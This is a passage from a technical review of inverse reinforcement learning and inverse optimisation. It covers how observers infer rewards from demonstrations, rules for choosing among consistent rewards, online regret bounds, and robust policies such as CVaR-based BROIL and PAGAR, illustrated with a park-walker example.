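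Although the declared level is too low here, the set still includes a reward of 4/7 for the right path and 3/7 for the wrong one, which ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. A flattened copy of the true reward remains in the set at any declared level above zero, because mixing a reward with a constant one reduces every demonstrator's shortfall in proportion. At a level of zero, only the constant reward is left. If the observer instead uses feature weights of a fixed length, there is usually no flattened copy, so a level that is too low excludes the true direction altogether.

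Knowing which demonstrator is better would help. Under the true reward, the careful walker outperforms the careless one by 0.6. If the observer knows only that the difference is at least 0.3, the right path's advantage must be at least 0.5. This narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1 when the levels are correct. If the careless walker's level is wrongly set to 0.1, no reward fits, which tells the observer that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues propose constraints of this kind to rule out nearly constant rewards, but at this fork the observer can also use them to detect a false level.

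### Assuming that the reward is simple

An observer who can't collect more data can narrow the set by assuming the reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. The ambiguity is worse here because the unknown function V can differ at every step.

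One assumption that narrows the set is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. An algorithm based on this assumption starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes. In a 25-cell grid world with 50 steps and five real changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy. From recorded trajectories, it found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 with a million, and all five with eight million. Eight million trajectories provide an average of 320,000 observations for every cell at every step, which few observers could collect from a person.

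The other assumption is that the rewards at different times are all weighted sums of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. A table with these rewards as its columns therefore has low rank. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a convex substitute, the sum of the table's singular values. They learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid world, then used it in two altered versions, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. The resulting policies predicted the right behaviour almost as well as the policies for the true reward, and better than those from two other methods.

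Assuming that the reward is simple can exclude the true reward even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes, which a new observation cannot do. For example, if an animal's thirst grows a little at every step, a reward that changes only a few times will be wrong even if it explains all the behaviour.

### Asking about neglected features

Asking the person is sometimes a quicker way to narrow the set. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature its own β. When a feature's β is zero, every weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well. Under strict half-space constraints, the neglect would instead count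 as a preference, which might exclude the true reward.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they attend to within a narrow range. It compares this variation with the variation in simulations where a demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily for that feature and the old ones more heavily for the rest.

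In simulations with four relevant features, up to five targeted demonstrations generally recovered the reward better than the same number about randomly chosen features. The advantage remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects. Merker and colleagues note that comparing every combination of neglected features takes exponentially more computation as features are added. But their model treats the variation in each feature as independent. If the prior does too, the robot can judge each feature separately, so a hundred features need only a hundred tests. Real features are often correlated, however, which violates the independence assumption.

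The researchers also tested the questions on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it currently rated best, or named the neglected feature. The researchers always gave it the correct feature to name, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find that feature itself. Naming the feature improved the robot's choices by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 covers the full range of true rewards. The choices got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path.

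Most of this benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name also made the robot's choices worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The question helped mainly because the robot learned from it what the person was attending to, which it could not have inferred from the demonstrations alone.

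## Which reward should be picked from the set, and how much is lost?

An observer who cannot narrow the set further still has to act, and most planning algorithms need a single reward. Every reward in the set explains the observed choices, but some would also allow much worse ones.

### Why an arbitrary member is not enough

In the park, a reward that gives shade and quiet equal weight is consistent with the walker's choices at all three forks. But it scores the two paths at the third fork equally, so a robot using this reward might take the path that is worse for the walker.

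Brown and colleagues count a robot's reward as aligned with a person's if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. To guarantee this, they make the half-space constraints strict:

w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal under the person's reward, and every action b that isn't. The weights that pass form the aligned reward polytope. It excludes the zero reward, because 0 is not greater than 0, and it excludes equal weights in the park because of the tie at the third fork.

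If the person finds two actions equally good, the polytope has no constraint between them and the robot may prefer either, so building the polytope requires knowing which actions are tied. A tester who knows the person's reward can identify the ties, but an observer with only recordings can't tell whether the person passed over an action because it was worse or happened to choose an equally good one. If the actions are tied, requiring the chosen one to be strictly better excludes the true reward. It is therefore safer to include the set's boundary when estimating the set, and to avoid the boundary when choosing a reward to act on.

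Every reward in the polytope has zero regret in the environment that produced the constraints. The choice among them matters when the observer has seen only some of the person's decisions, has measured the features with error, or wants to use the reward in a different environment.

### Staying away from the constraints

The maximum-margin rule is one way to avoid the edges. Among weight vectors of length 1, it picks the one that maximizes the chosen option's smallest lead over any rejected option. At the three forks, this gives quiet 1.5 times the weight of shade, which happens to be the true ratio.

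A lead can be large just because the options differ a lot. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, divide each lead by the length of the feature difference, which gives the sine of the angle between the weights and the constraint's boundary. The reward that maximises the smallest of these angles is the incentre. In the park example, the incentre is halfway between the edges of the wedge and gives quiet 1.39 times the weight of shade.

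The incentre is the reward that tolerates the largest error in the constraints. If its nearest boundary is 10° away, it still satisfies the corrected constraints as long as errors tilted each boundary by less than 10°.

It is also easy to compute with many features. The observer finds the shortest vector w for which

w · x ≥ ‖x‖ for every difference x between a chosen and a rejected option

and rescales it to length 1. This is a convex programme, which standard software can solve with hundreds of features, so long as the set has some volume. The number of alternatives is a bigger problem. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and each order adds a constraint.

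If no reward fits all the data, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues let each decision violate its constraints at a price. The price of a decision is

max over alternatives of [the alternative's lead over the chosen option + its distance from the chosen option]

Without the distance term, this quantity would be the shortfall that reward compatibility measures, and the zero reward would score perfectly. The distance term requires a reward to make the chosen option clearly better than distant alternatives. Computing the quantity takes one search for the worst alternative, without listing all the delivery orders. Maximum-margin planning, an established method for learning from demonstrations, is a version of the same programme that measures distance by counting the places where two options differ.

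### Staying close to every candidate

The circumcentre is the direction that minimises the largest angle to any reward in the set. It protects against the worst-case true reward rather than errors in the constraints. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, proved that when this largest angle, α, is less than 90°, acting on the circumcentre loses at most sin α on any new decision. They scale the true reward to length 1 and limit the feature difference between any two options to length 1, so the loss can never exceed 1. For some sets with the same angle, no other rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

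In two dimensions, the circumcentre and incentre are the same. They can differ when there are three features. Suppose the walker also notices flowers, and three new forks give these constraints:

- The walker takes a path with one more unit of flowers and no other difference, so w₃ ≥ 0.
- The walker prefers a unit of shade to a unit of flowers, so w₁ ≥ w₃.
- The walker prefers a unit of quiet to a unit of flowers, so w₂ ≥ w₃.

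The result is a three-sided cone with edges along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The table includes the centroid, the average of the set, calculated with weights that add up to 1.

| Rule | Weights on shade, quiet and flowers | Largest angle to a member | Smallest angle to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcentre | 1, 1, 0 | 45° | 0° |
| Centroid | 1, 1, 0.25 | 45.9° | 10.0° |
| Incentre | 1, 1, 0.41 | 47.3° | 16.3° |
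| Maximum margin | 1, 1, 0.5 | 48.2° | 13.6° |

A reward for shade alone and a reward for quiet alone are 90° apart, and only the direction halfway between them is within 45° of both. The circumcentre therefore gives flowers no weight, even though the walker went out of their way for them at the first of these forks. It scores the two paths there equally, so if the walker really likes flowers, the circumcentre is outside the aligned reward polytope. The incentre avoids this, and its worst possible loss is only slightly higher, at 0.73 instead of 0.71.

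All four rewards explain the walker's choices, but they can rank new paths differently. If one path has an extra unit of shade and another has three extra units of flowers, the circumcentre and centroid rank the shadier path higher, while the incentre and maximum margin rank the path with more flowers higher. The shadier path is better if the true weights are 5, 5 and 1, and the other is better if they are 5, 5 and 4. Both weightings are in the set, so no selection rule can be right in both cases.

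The circumcentre is also much harder to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that even finding the member furthest from a given candidate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The furthest member is on one of the cone's edges, and a cone with 100 features and 198 constraints can have 6 × 10²⁹ edges. If the data are inconsistent and only the zero reward is left, the circumcentre isn't defined.

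Even an exact circumcentre may offer little protection when there are many features. Suppose the observer knows only that all the weights are non-negative. The circumcentre then gives every feature equal weight, and the rewards furthest from it each depend on a single feature. The worst possible loss is √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.71 with two features and 0.995 with a hundred. One alternative to picking a reward is a policy that hedges over the whole set, but with a hundred features the set still contains many rewards to hedge against.

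### Averaging over the set

That worst case is very unusual. With a hundred non-negative weights, a typical member of the set is about 37° from equal weights, while the furthest is 84° away. An observer who cares about typical losses might therefore prefer the centroid.

Planning for the centroid, which is the average of the rewards in the set, gives the policy with the lowest average regret over the set, in the original environment or a new one. This holds because a policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the set equals its return under the centroid. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use this to transfer behaviour to environments with different dynamics or extra restrictions.

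The average depends on how the observer spreads probability over the set. In the flower example, letting each weight go up to 1, instead of making the weights add up to 1, raises the centroid's weight on flowers from 0.25 to 0.4. This switches the path chosen at the new fork from shade to flowers, without any new evidence about the walker.

Lazzati and Metelli show that the most common choice, a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies before the observer has seen anything. Suppose a walker can go straight home or carry on to a second fork with ten paths, and the discount factor is 0.5. Carrying on is better under 68% of these rewards, because the best of ten random rewards is usually high. Their alternative makes every deterministic policy equally likely in advance for an optimal demonstrator. One odd consequence is that if a map lists one of the ten paths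 twice, the prior probability that the walker takes that path nearly doubles.

Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid under their priors, and an efficient way to estimate it from demonstrations alone. They treat the reward as a separate number for each state and action. With linear features and half-space constraints, an observer can estimate the centroid by sampling, which works much better for averages than for extremes. If the constraints contradict each other, the set is empty and has no centroid, but the mean of a Bayesian posterior can replace it.

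### Fitting noisy choices

The maximum-entropy rule chooses reward weights without starting from the consistent set. It assumes the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, and finds the weights under which such an agent would collect the same features, on average, as the real demonstrator. With linear rewards, this is a convex problem, so adding features does little harm, but each step requires solving a planning problem. The rule can handle contradictory choices because its model of the demonstrator allows for some mistakes.

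If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the fit keeps improving as the weight vector gets longer, so the observer has to limit its length. With a very high limit, the fit depends mostly on the choice whose options are closest in reward, and maximum entropy picks nearly the same direction as maximum margin. With a very low limit, it picks nearly the direction of the summed feature differences. At the three forks with flowers, the sum is (1, 1, −1), so the observer concludes that the walker dislikes flowers. The weight on flowers is negative for any limit below about 1.55, which contradicts the walker's choice at the first of these forks. The maximum-entropy reward can therefore be outside the consistent set even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

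### Learning from each mistake

All these rules pick a reward once and then live with it. In online inverse linear optimisation, the learner gets corrected. Each day, someone presents a set of options. The learner recommends one, then sees which one the expert would have chosen, but not how much worse the recommendation was. The learner's total regret is

w* · (x₁ − x̂₁) + w* · (x₂ − x̂₂) + … + w* · (x_T − x̂_T)

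where w* is the expert's true reward, x_t is the features of the expert's choice on day t, and x̂_t is the features of the recommended option. In the bounds that follow, unless noted otherwise, w* and every option have length at most 1, so a single recommendation can lose at most 2.

Suppose the learner recommends the best option under an estimate ŵ, and the expert chooses another. Under the true reward, the expert's option is at least as good as the recommended one. This adds a half-space constraint to the set, and ŵ lies on the boundary of that half-space or outside it, because ŵ rates the recommended option at least as highly as the expert's. The learner gains the most information from a mistake when the new constraint removes a large part of the set. A good algorithm ensures that mistakes that lose a lot of reward also do this.

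Picking the circumcentre each day fails this test. In the flower example, suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1), scaled to length 1. Someone offers two paths, one with an extra unit of flowers and the other with slightly more shade and quiet. The circumcentre gives flowers no weight, so the learner recommends the second path and loses almost 0.58. The correction rules out only the rewards that give flowers almost no weight. The new circumcentre is on the edge of the new set, so the same thing can happen the next day. Besbes and colleagues proved that the total regret can grow in proportion to T.

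They fixed this by enclosing the set in a slightly larger cone with an elliptical cross-section, whose centre is well inside it. This limits the total regret to order d⁴ log T. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this bound to order d log T by using the centroid of a slightly enlarged set. A cut that passes through the centroid of a convex body, or removes it, removes at least 37% of the volume. To bring the daily loss down to about 1/T, the learner may have to shrink the set to a width of 1/T in all d dimensions, which reduces its volume by a factor of about Tᵈ. This takes on the order of d log T cuts.

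However, keeping track of the set takes more computation every day because the list of constraints keeps growing. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the centroid method takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations a day, or 10¹⁹ with d = 100 features and T = 1,000 days. Their own method achieves the same regret bound without storing the set. It keeps one estimate and a d-by-d table that summarizes past observations, and its daily computation doesn't grow with T.

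### Regret that stops growing

A bound of d log T still allows the learner's total loss to grow forever, though more and more slowly. Gollapudi and colleagues also gave a bound that didn't depend on T, but it grew exponentially with d. Several papers in 2026 replaced it with much smaller bounds.

| Method | Total regret, up to a constant | Picks a reward before seeing the options? | Daily computation |
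|---|---|---|---|
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | Yes | About d⁵T³ |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | Yes | About d², plus a projection |
| Dewasurendra | d | No | Exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | Yes | About d² |
| Sakaue | √d on average | No | Exponential in d |

The three methods that pick a reward first also have to find the best option under it each day.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, describe the most practical of the methods whose regret stops growing. Their learner starts with an estimate p = 0 and a matrix H equal to the identity. After a mistake, let v be the vector of length 1 that points from the recommended option to the expert's. The learner updates

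H ← H + (τ/s)vvᵀ, where s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v) before the update

p ← p + αH⁻¹v

where α and τ are fixed constants. H records how much the learner has already learned in each direction, so the estimate takes long steps in new directions and short ones in familiar directions.

Dividing by s removes log T. In the proof, the regret depends on the sum of the squares of s. With one feature and no division, these squares shrink like 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, like log T. With the division, they shrink like 1/t², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays finite. Cai and colleagues report that an AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result, and that they verified the proofs.

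Their theorem limits the total regret to about 21d, or 2,100 with a hundred features. Each day's recommendation can lose at most 2, so the total couldn't exceed 2,100 in roughly the first thousand days even without the theorem. The limit can be much lower if the options vary in only a few ways. When all the differences between recommended and chosen options lie in a space of k dimensions, a variant of the method has a regret of at most 84k, even if the learner doesn't know k in advance. For example, if a hundred measurements of a park are all weighted sums of the same five quantities, the regret is at most 420.

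*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduces the regret bound's dependence on d to √d. Its learner scores every pair of available options at several levels of precision, then recommends an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option beats the mixture under the current scores. It never selects a reward. The bound applies to the average regret over these random choices. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this bound.

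The improvement is theoretical for now. Sakaue's bound is 2²¹√d, or about two million times √d, so it is lower than Cai and colleagues' bound only when there are more than about ten billion features. Sakaue didn't try to make the constant small.

### Why nobody can do better than √d

Suppose every true weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign decided by a coin toss. On each of the first d days, the learner chooses between one unit of a new feature and minus one unit of it. Earlier observations give no information about the sign of the new feature's weight, so the learner is wrong half the time, and each mistake loses 2/√d. The average loss is 1/√d a day, which adds up to √d over the d days.

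Sakaue and colleagues stated a lower bound on regret of order d in 2025, which is consistent with an algorithm whose regret is of order √d because the two results scale the reward differently. If every weight is 1 or −1, the reward has length √d, so each day's regret is √d times as large as it would be with a reward of length 1, and the total is of order d. Rescaling the reward to length 1 brings the total back to order √d.

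The learner has difficulty matching this bound partly because it doesn't know how much it loses with each mistake. Cai and colleagues show that in a closely related game where the learner finds out each loss, a simple deterministic rule has regret at most √d. Knowing the exact loss turns an inequality into an equation, so each mistake with a nonzero loss settles one dimension for good, and there can be at most d such mistakes.

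### What happens when the expert is wrong?

A false constraint does much less damage to a learner that doesn't keep a strict set. Cai and colleagues' original bound holds even if the expert never chooses the best option, as long as the expert's choice each day is at least as good as the learner's. Regret then measures how much worse the learner's choices are than the expert's.

If the expert's option is sometimes worse than the learner's, let C be the sum of the shortfalls, each divided by the length of the difference between the two options' features. A version of the algorithm with smaller steps has regret of order d + C for d features. Suppose an expert makes 150 mistakes in a thousand choices, each time picking an option that is worse by 0.05 and whose features are one unit away from the better option's. Then C is at most 7.5, which adds at most 90 to a bound of about 2,800 for a hundred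 features.

The learner has to know an upper limit on C in advance. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited distance in total. If false choices push it too far off, it may never recover, even if the expert is always right from then on. The 2025 method of Sakaue and colleagues doesn't need such a limit. Its regret is of order d log T + √(Δd log T), where Δ is the expert's total shortfall from the best options. The method therefore tolerates large mistakes better, but its regret keeps growing with T.

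With some kinds of options, the learner can detect mistakes. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies problems in which an expert can improve any bad choice by swapping one item for another. Suppose someone packs exactly five items each morning from whichever of a hundred are available. If no two items are worth the same to them, each item they pack is worth more than each available item they leave behind. A learner can record these comparisons, rank the items in any order that agrees with them, and recommend the top five available. Every mistake reveals at least one new comparison, and a hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so the learner can make at most 4,950 mistakes.

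A more careful version has regret of order d log d if the loss from any single mistake is bounded. If the records imply a cycle, such as a map being worth more than a torch, the torch more than a hat, and the hat more than the map, some choice must have been wrong, and the learner starts again. With C wrong choices, the regret is of order (C + 1)d log d, and the learner doesn't need C as an input.

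### Low regret without the true reward

The packing example also shows how a learner can make good recommendations without identifying the reward. When the number of items is fixed, only the order of their values matters. Suppose the map, torch and hat are worth 5, 2 and 1, but the learner believes they are worth 5, 4 and 3. The learner will always recommend the right items, so it has no more mistakes to learn from, and its values stay wrong. Oki and Sakaue defend regret as a measure because parts of the reward that never affect the best choice can't be inferred accurately from choices.

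These parts can start to matter in a new environment. Suppose the bag now has room for either the map alone or the torch and hat together. The learner recommends the torch and hat, which it estimates are worth 7, but their true value is 3 and the map's is 5. In sequential tasks, a change in the dynamics can have the same effect, because reward transformations that were harmless before may change which policy is best.

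The online bounds of Cai and colleagues and of Sakaue allow for such changes, because they hold for any sequence of options, including one that switches to a new kind of problem halfway through. But they require someone to keep showing the learner the right choice. When the person packs the map, the learner can infer that the map is worth at least as much as the torch and hat together. Without such corrections in the new environment, the learner would lose 2 every morning.

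## Can a policy be made safe against every reward in the set?

An observer can look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward in the set, rather than picking one reward before acting. If the set contains the true reward, the policy will do at least as well under it as in the worst case across the set, though this guarantee can be weak when the set is wide.

Copying the demonstrator is safe in its own environment when the constraints are exact, because its policy is then optimal under every reward in the set. Hedging across rewards becomes useful when the environment is new or the constraints have slack.

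### Three measures of safety

Suppose a guide must choose a path for the walker in a new park that has footbridges. None of the walker's earlier choices involved a bridge, so any weight on bridges fits them. The guide knows that the walker values a unit of shade at 2 and a unit of quiet at 3, and considers three rewards, which value each bridge at 3, 0 or −3. Based on what other walkers like, the guide gives these rewards probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows the return of each path:

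| Path | Shade | Quiet | Likes bridges (60%) | Indifferent (30%) | Dislikes bridges (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bridges | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One bridge | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Two bridges | 1 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 2 |

The guide could compare the paths by any of these measures:

- **Worst-case return** is the policy's lowest return under any reward in the set.
- **Worst-case regret** is the largest amount by which the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward.
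- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the policy's average return over the worst fraction of the posterior, here the worst 20%.

| Path | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridges | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| One bridge | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Two bridges | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The path without bridges has a worst-case regret of 9 because a walker who likes bridges could have had 14 instead of 5. For the path with one bridge, the worst 20% consists of the 10% chance that the walker dislikes bridges and another 10% in which they are indifferent, so the CVaR is the average of 4 and 7.

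The path with no bridges has the highest worst-case return, the path with one has the highest CVaR, and the path with two has the lowest worst-case regret. If the guide tosses a coin to choose between the paths with one and two bridges, the worst-case expected regret falls further, to 2.

### Maximising the worst-case return

Huang and colleagues maximise the worst-case return over the consistent reward polytope. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward in the set that gives that policy the lowest return. The solution is the largest number z for which some policy has a return of at least z under every reward in the set.

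This is a linear programme with too many constraints to list, but separation oracles can find the violated ones. Given a planner that solves any single-reward problem exactly in polynomial time, Huang and colleagues prove that the whole problem takes polynomial time. The method is slow in practice because it runs one ellipsoid search inside another, so they also propose playing the game repeatedly:

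1. Find the best policy for the sum of the opponent's past rewards, plus some random noise.
2. Find the reward in the set that gives the past policies the lowest total return, again with some noise.
3. After T rounds, pick one of the T policies at random and follow it.

With d features, and with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the resulting worst-case return is below the best possible one by at most

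d²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T

Doubling the number of features therefore requires 16 times as many rounds for the same error bound. In a 50-by-50 grid world with 25 features, the algorithm seemed to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer. After 325 rounds, the formula gives an error bound of about 450 with 90% confidence, which is far more than the whole range of returns in such a world. The evidence of convergence is therefore empirical.

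In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the demonstrator crossed a 10-by-10 grid world with four types of terrain. The learned policy then had to cross a 50-by-50 world with a fifth type that the demonstrator had never encountered. It avoided the new terrain completely, while a comparison policy that guessed the terrain's weight at random crossed some of it. But the researchers used only maps on which a planner could reach the goal under every reward in the set, so the experiment didn't test what happens when caution keeps the policy from reaching the goal.

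A second experiment shows that a cautious policy can give up reward. A cart had to balance a pole while moving along a track with a blue zone and a yellow zone. One demonstrator had practised with only the blue zone, which carried a penalty, and had learned to avoid it. A policy based on this demonstrator avoided both zones, and so gave up the 2 extra points per step available in the yellow zone. When the researchers added a second demonstrator, who had practised with only the yellow zone and earned those points, the policy moved into the yellow zone.

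### Caution in high dimensions

Maximising worst-case return can rule out nearly every unfamiliar option when there are many features. Suppose a new path beats a familiar one by 20 on known features, but also has 0.2 units of each of a hundred unknown ones. If each unknown weight could be anywhere from −3 to 3, together they could subtract 60 and make the new path 40 worse, so a guide who maximises worst-case return rejects it. But if the weights are independent and evenly spread over that range, their total effect has a standard deviation of only about 3.5, and the probability that the new path is worse is less than one in a hundred million.

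The worst possible total grows in proportion to the number of unknown features, while a typical total grows only with the square root of that number. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that the guide should minimise worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case return. The new path has a known advantage of 20, and its unknown features might add or subtract up to 60, so taking it could lose at most 40, while refusing it could lose 80. A guide who minimises worst-case regret therefore takes the new path, but a guarantee of losing no more than 40 is not very reassuring.

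Another advantage of regret is that it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every path's return under one reward. Suppose a walker who dislikes bridges gets 10 units of enjoyment just from being in the park. This adds 10 to every path's return under that walker's reward, so it doesn't affect the walker's choices and the guide can't infer it from them. But the worst-case returns of the three paths become 5, 7 and 8, so a guide who maximizes worst-case return would now choose two bridges, the path this walker likes least.

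Regret still depends on the reward's scale. If we triple the returns for the walker who dislikes bridges, the path with two bridges has a worst-case regret of 9, and the path with one bridge becomes the best choice. Without a limit on scale, any policy that isn't optimal under every reward in the set has infinite worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli therefore say the set must be bounded, and add that it's unclear what bias a particular bound introduces.

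Minimising worst-case regret is also computationally harder than maximising worst-case return. The observer can find a policy's worst-case return by minimising a linear function over a convex set. Worst-case regret also depends on the best alternative policy, which changes with the reward, so finding it means maximising a convex function, which is generally hard.

### Minimising regret with an antagonist

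*PAGAR* (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward; Zhou and Li, 2023) approximates the minimum worst-case regret with neural networks. The protagonist is the policy the observer will use, and the antagonist is a second policy trained to perform best under the current reward. The method repeatedly adjusts the reward to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, then retrains both policies. A penalty discourages rewards that explain the demonstrations too poorly, so the search stays roughly within the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, with some slack.

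In a task that illustrates the benefit, a policy must visit each of two places with a probability of at least 50%, which requires taking a certain first action between 50% and about 70% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL put all the reward on one place, so its policy took that action every time and reached the other place less than 25% of the time. PAGAR succeeded when the set also included rewards that fitted the demonstrations less well.

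Their 2023 guarantee covers tasks that a policy either passes or fails. For example, suppose returns under some reward range from 0 to 10. Every policy that scores at least 8 passes, every policy that scores 2 or less fails, and policies in between may do either. Zhou and Li call a reward like this aligned with the task. If it is the only aligned reward in the set, the theorem requires the following:

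- The uncertain range, which is 6 wide here, is wider than both the passing range and the failing range.
- Some policy scores at least 8 under the aligned reward and has a regret below 6 under every misaligned reward in the set.

The protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret, so its regret must also be below 6. It therefore scores more than 4 under the aligned reward, which keeps it out of the range where failure is certain, but a policy that scores 5 might still fail.

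*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) fixes this by redefining an aligned reward as one under which every acceptable policy for the task scores higher than every unacceptable one. Suppose acceptable policies score at least 4, and every policy scoring above 8 does the task at least as well as every policy scoring below 8. The theorem then requires a policy whose regret is at most 2 under the aligned reward and below 4 under every misaligned one. The protagonist's worst-case regret is below 4, so it scores more than 6 and is acceptable.

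These theorems only require the set to contain an aligned reward, so they can apply even when the true reward is outside it. But a wide set makes the condition on regret hard to meet. At the fork with a hundred unknown features, even the best random mixture of the two paths has a worst-case regret of about 27. Narrowing the set makes the condition easier to meet but may remove every aligned reward. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to how well the policy performs, which requires some way to tell whether the policy is doing the task.

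In experiments with mazes, the 2024 version learned from ten demonstrations, and in some tests from one, with less practice than the standard methods it built on. It also did better than those methods when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the one it had to solve. In four simulated robot tasks with fixed data, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score in three and left it unchanged in the fourth. The largest increase was from 80.8 to 92.9. These scores measure performance under each task's own reward, not how close the protagonist came to the lowest possible worst-case regret.

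### Weighting rewards by their probability

Giving every reward equal power to veto a policy ignores evidence about which rewards are likely. Brown, Niekum and Petrik's method, BROIL, uses samples from a Bayesian posterior and maximises

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the method maximises the average return, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst outcomes. In the park with bridges, the average returns are 5, 8.5 and 11. The guide would choose one bridge if λ is below 1/6 and two bridges if it is higher.

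CVaR is easy to optimise because of an equivalent formula:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − (average of max(σ − return, 0))/q]

where q is the fraction of the posterior that counts as the worst. For the path with one bridge, the maximum is at σ = 7. The only return below 7 is 4, which has a probability of 10%, so the CVaR is 7 − (0.1 × 3)/0.2 = 5.5. Using this formula, Brown and colleagues turn the whole problem into a linear programme. It takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop for thousands of states, once the posterior samples are available.

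Like worst-case return, CVaR is sensitive to adding a constant to every return under one reward. BROIL can avoid this by subtracting the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under each reward. If the demonstrator would take the path without bridges, the CVaRs become 0, 0.5 and 0. Adding 10 to every return for the walker who dislikes bridges no longer changes these values.

This baseline changed the policy in a grid world with white and red cells. The only demonstration stayed on white cells, so it didn't show how bad red cells were. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set λ to 0. The policy avoided red cells with the baseline, but without it the policy took a short cut through one, because white cells might also have negative rewards and the short cut reached the exit sooner.

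In another test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts under uncertain costs. The policy with the best average return never replaced them, even though old parts had a small chance of causing very expensive damage. At λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always replaced them in the oldest. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the CVaR while slightly reducing the average return.

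In the grid world, BROIL also had a better average and CVaR than a worst-case method and maximum-entropy IRL. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison doesn't test whether the posterior was right. They say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

With many features, a finite sample of rewards can make a gamble look safe. Suppose the posterior for k weights is symmetric about zero, so the observer has no idea whether each feature is good or bad. By Wendel's formula, if the observer draws 2k rewards, there is a 50% chance that some change to the features is an improvement under every one of them. Averaged over the whole posterior, that change is worth nothing, but if some policy can make it, the linear programme will treat it as a gain without risk. With 2,000 samples, the chance reaches 50% at about 1,000 such features,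 and with 100 samples it does so at about 50.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions. It improves a policy in small steps instead of solving a linear programme, but it still depends on the posterior. Lazzati and Metelli present the reward centroid as a compromise between picking an arbitrary reward and preparing for the worst. It is less cautious than BROIL because it gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. In the park, it selects the path with two bridges, which is the worst path for a walker who dislikes them.

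### When the true reward is missing

All these guarantees can fail if the set excludes the true reward. Suppose the walker really does dislike bridges, but once crossed one because the other path was flooded. The guide doesn't know about the flood, infers that the walker doesn't mind bridges, and removes the true reward from the set. Rescaling the other two probabilities to add up to 1 gives:

| Path | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | CVaR | Actual return | Actual regret |
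|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bridges | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One bridge | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Two bridges | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

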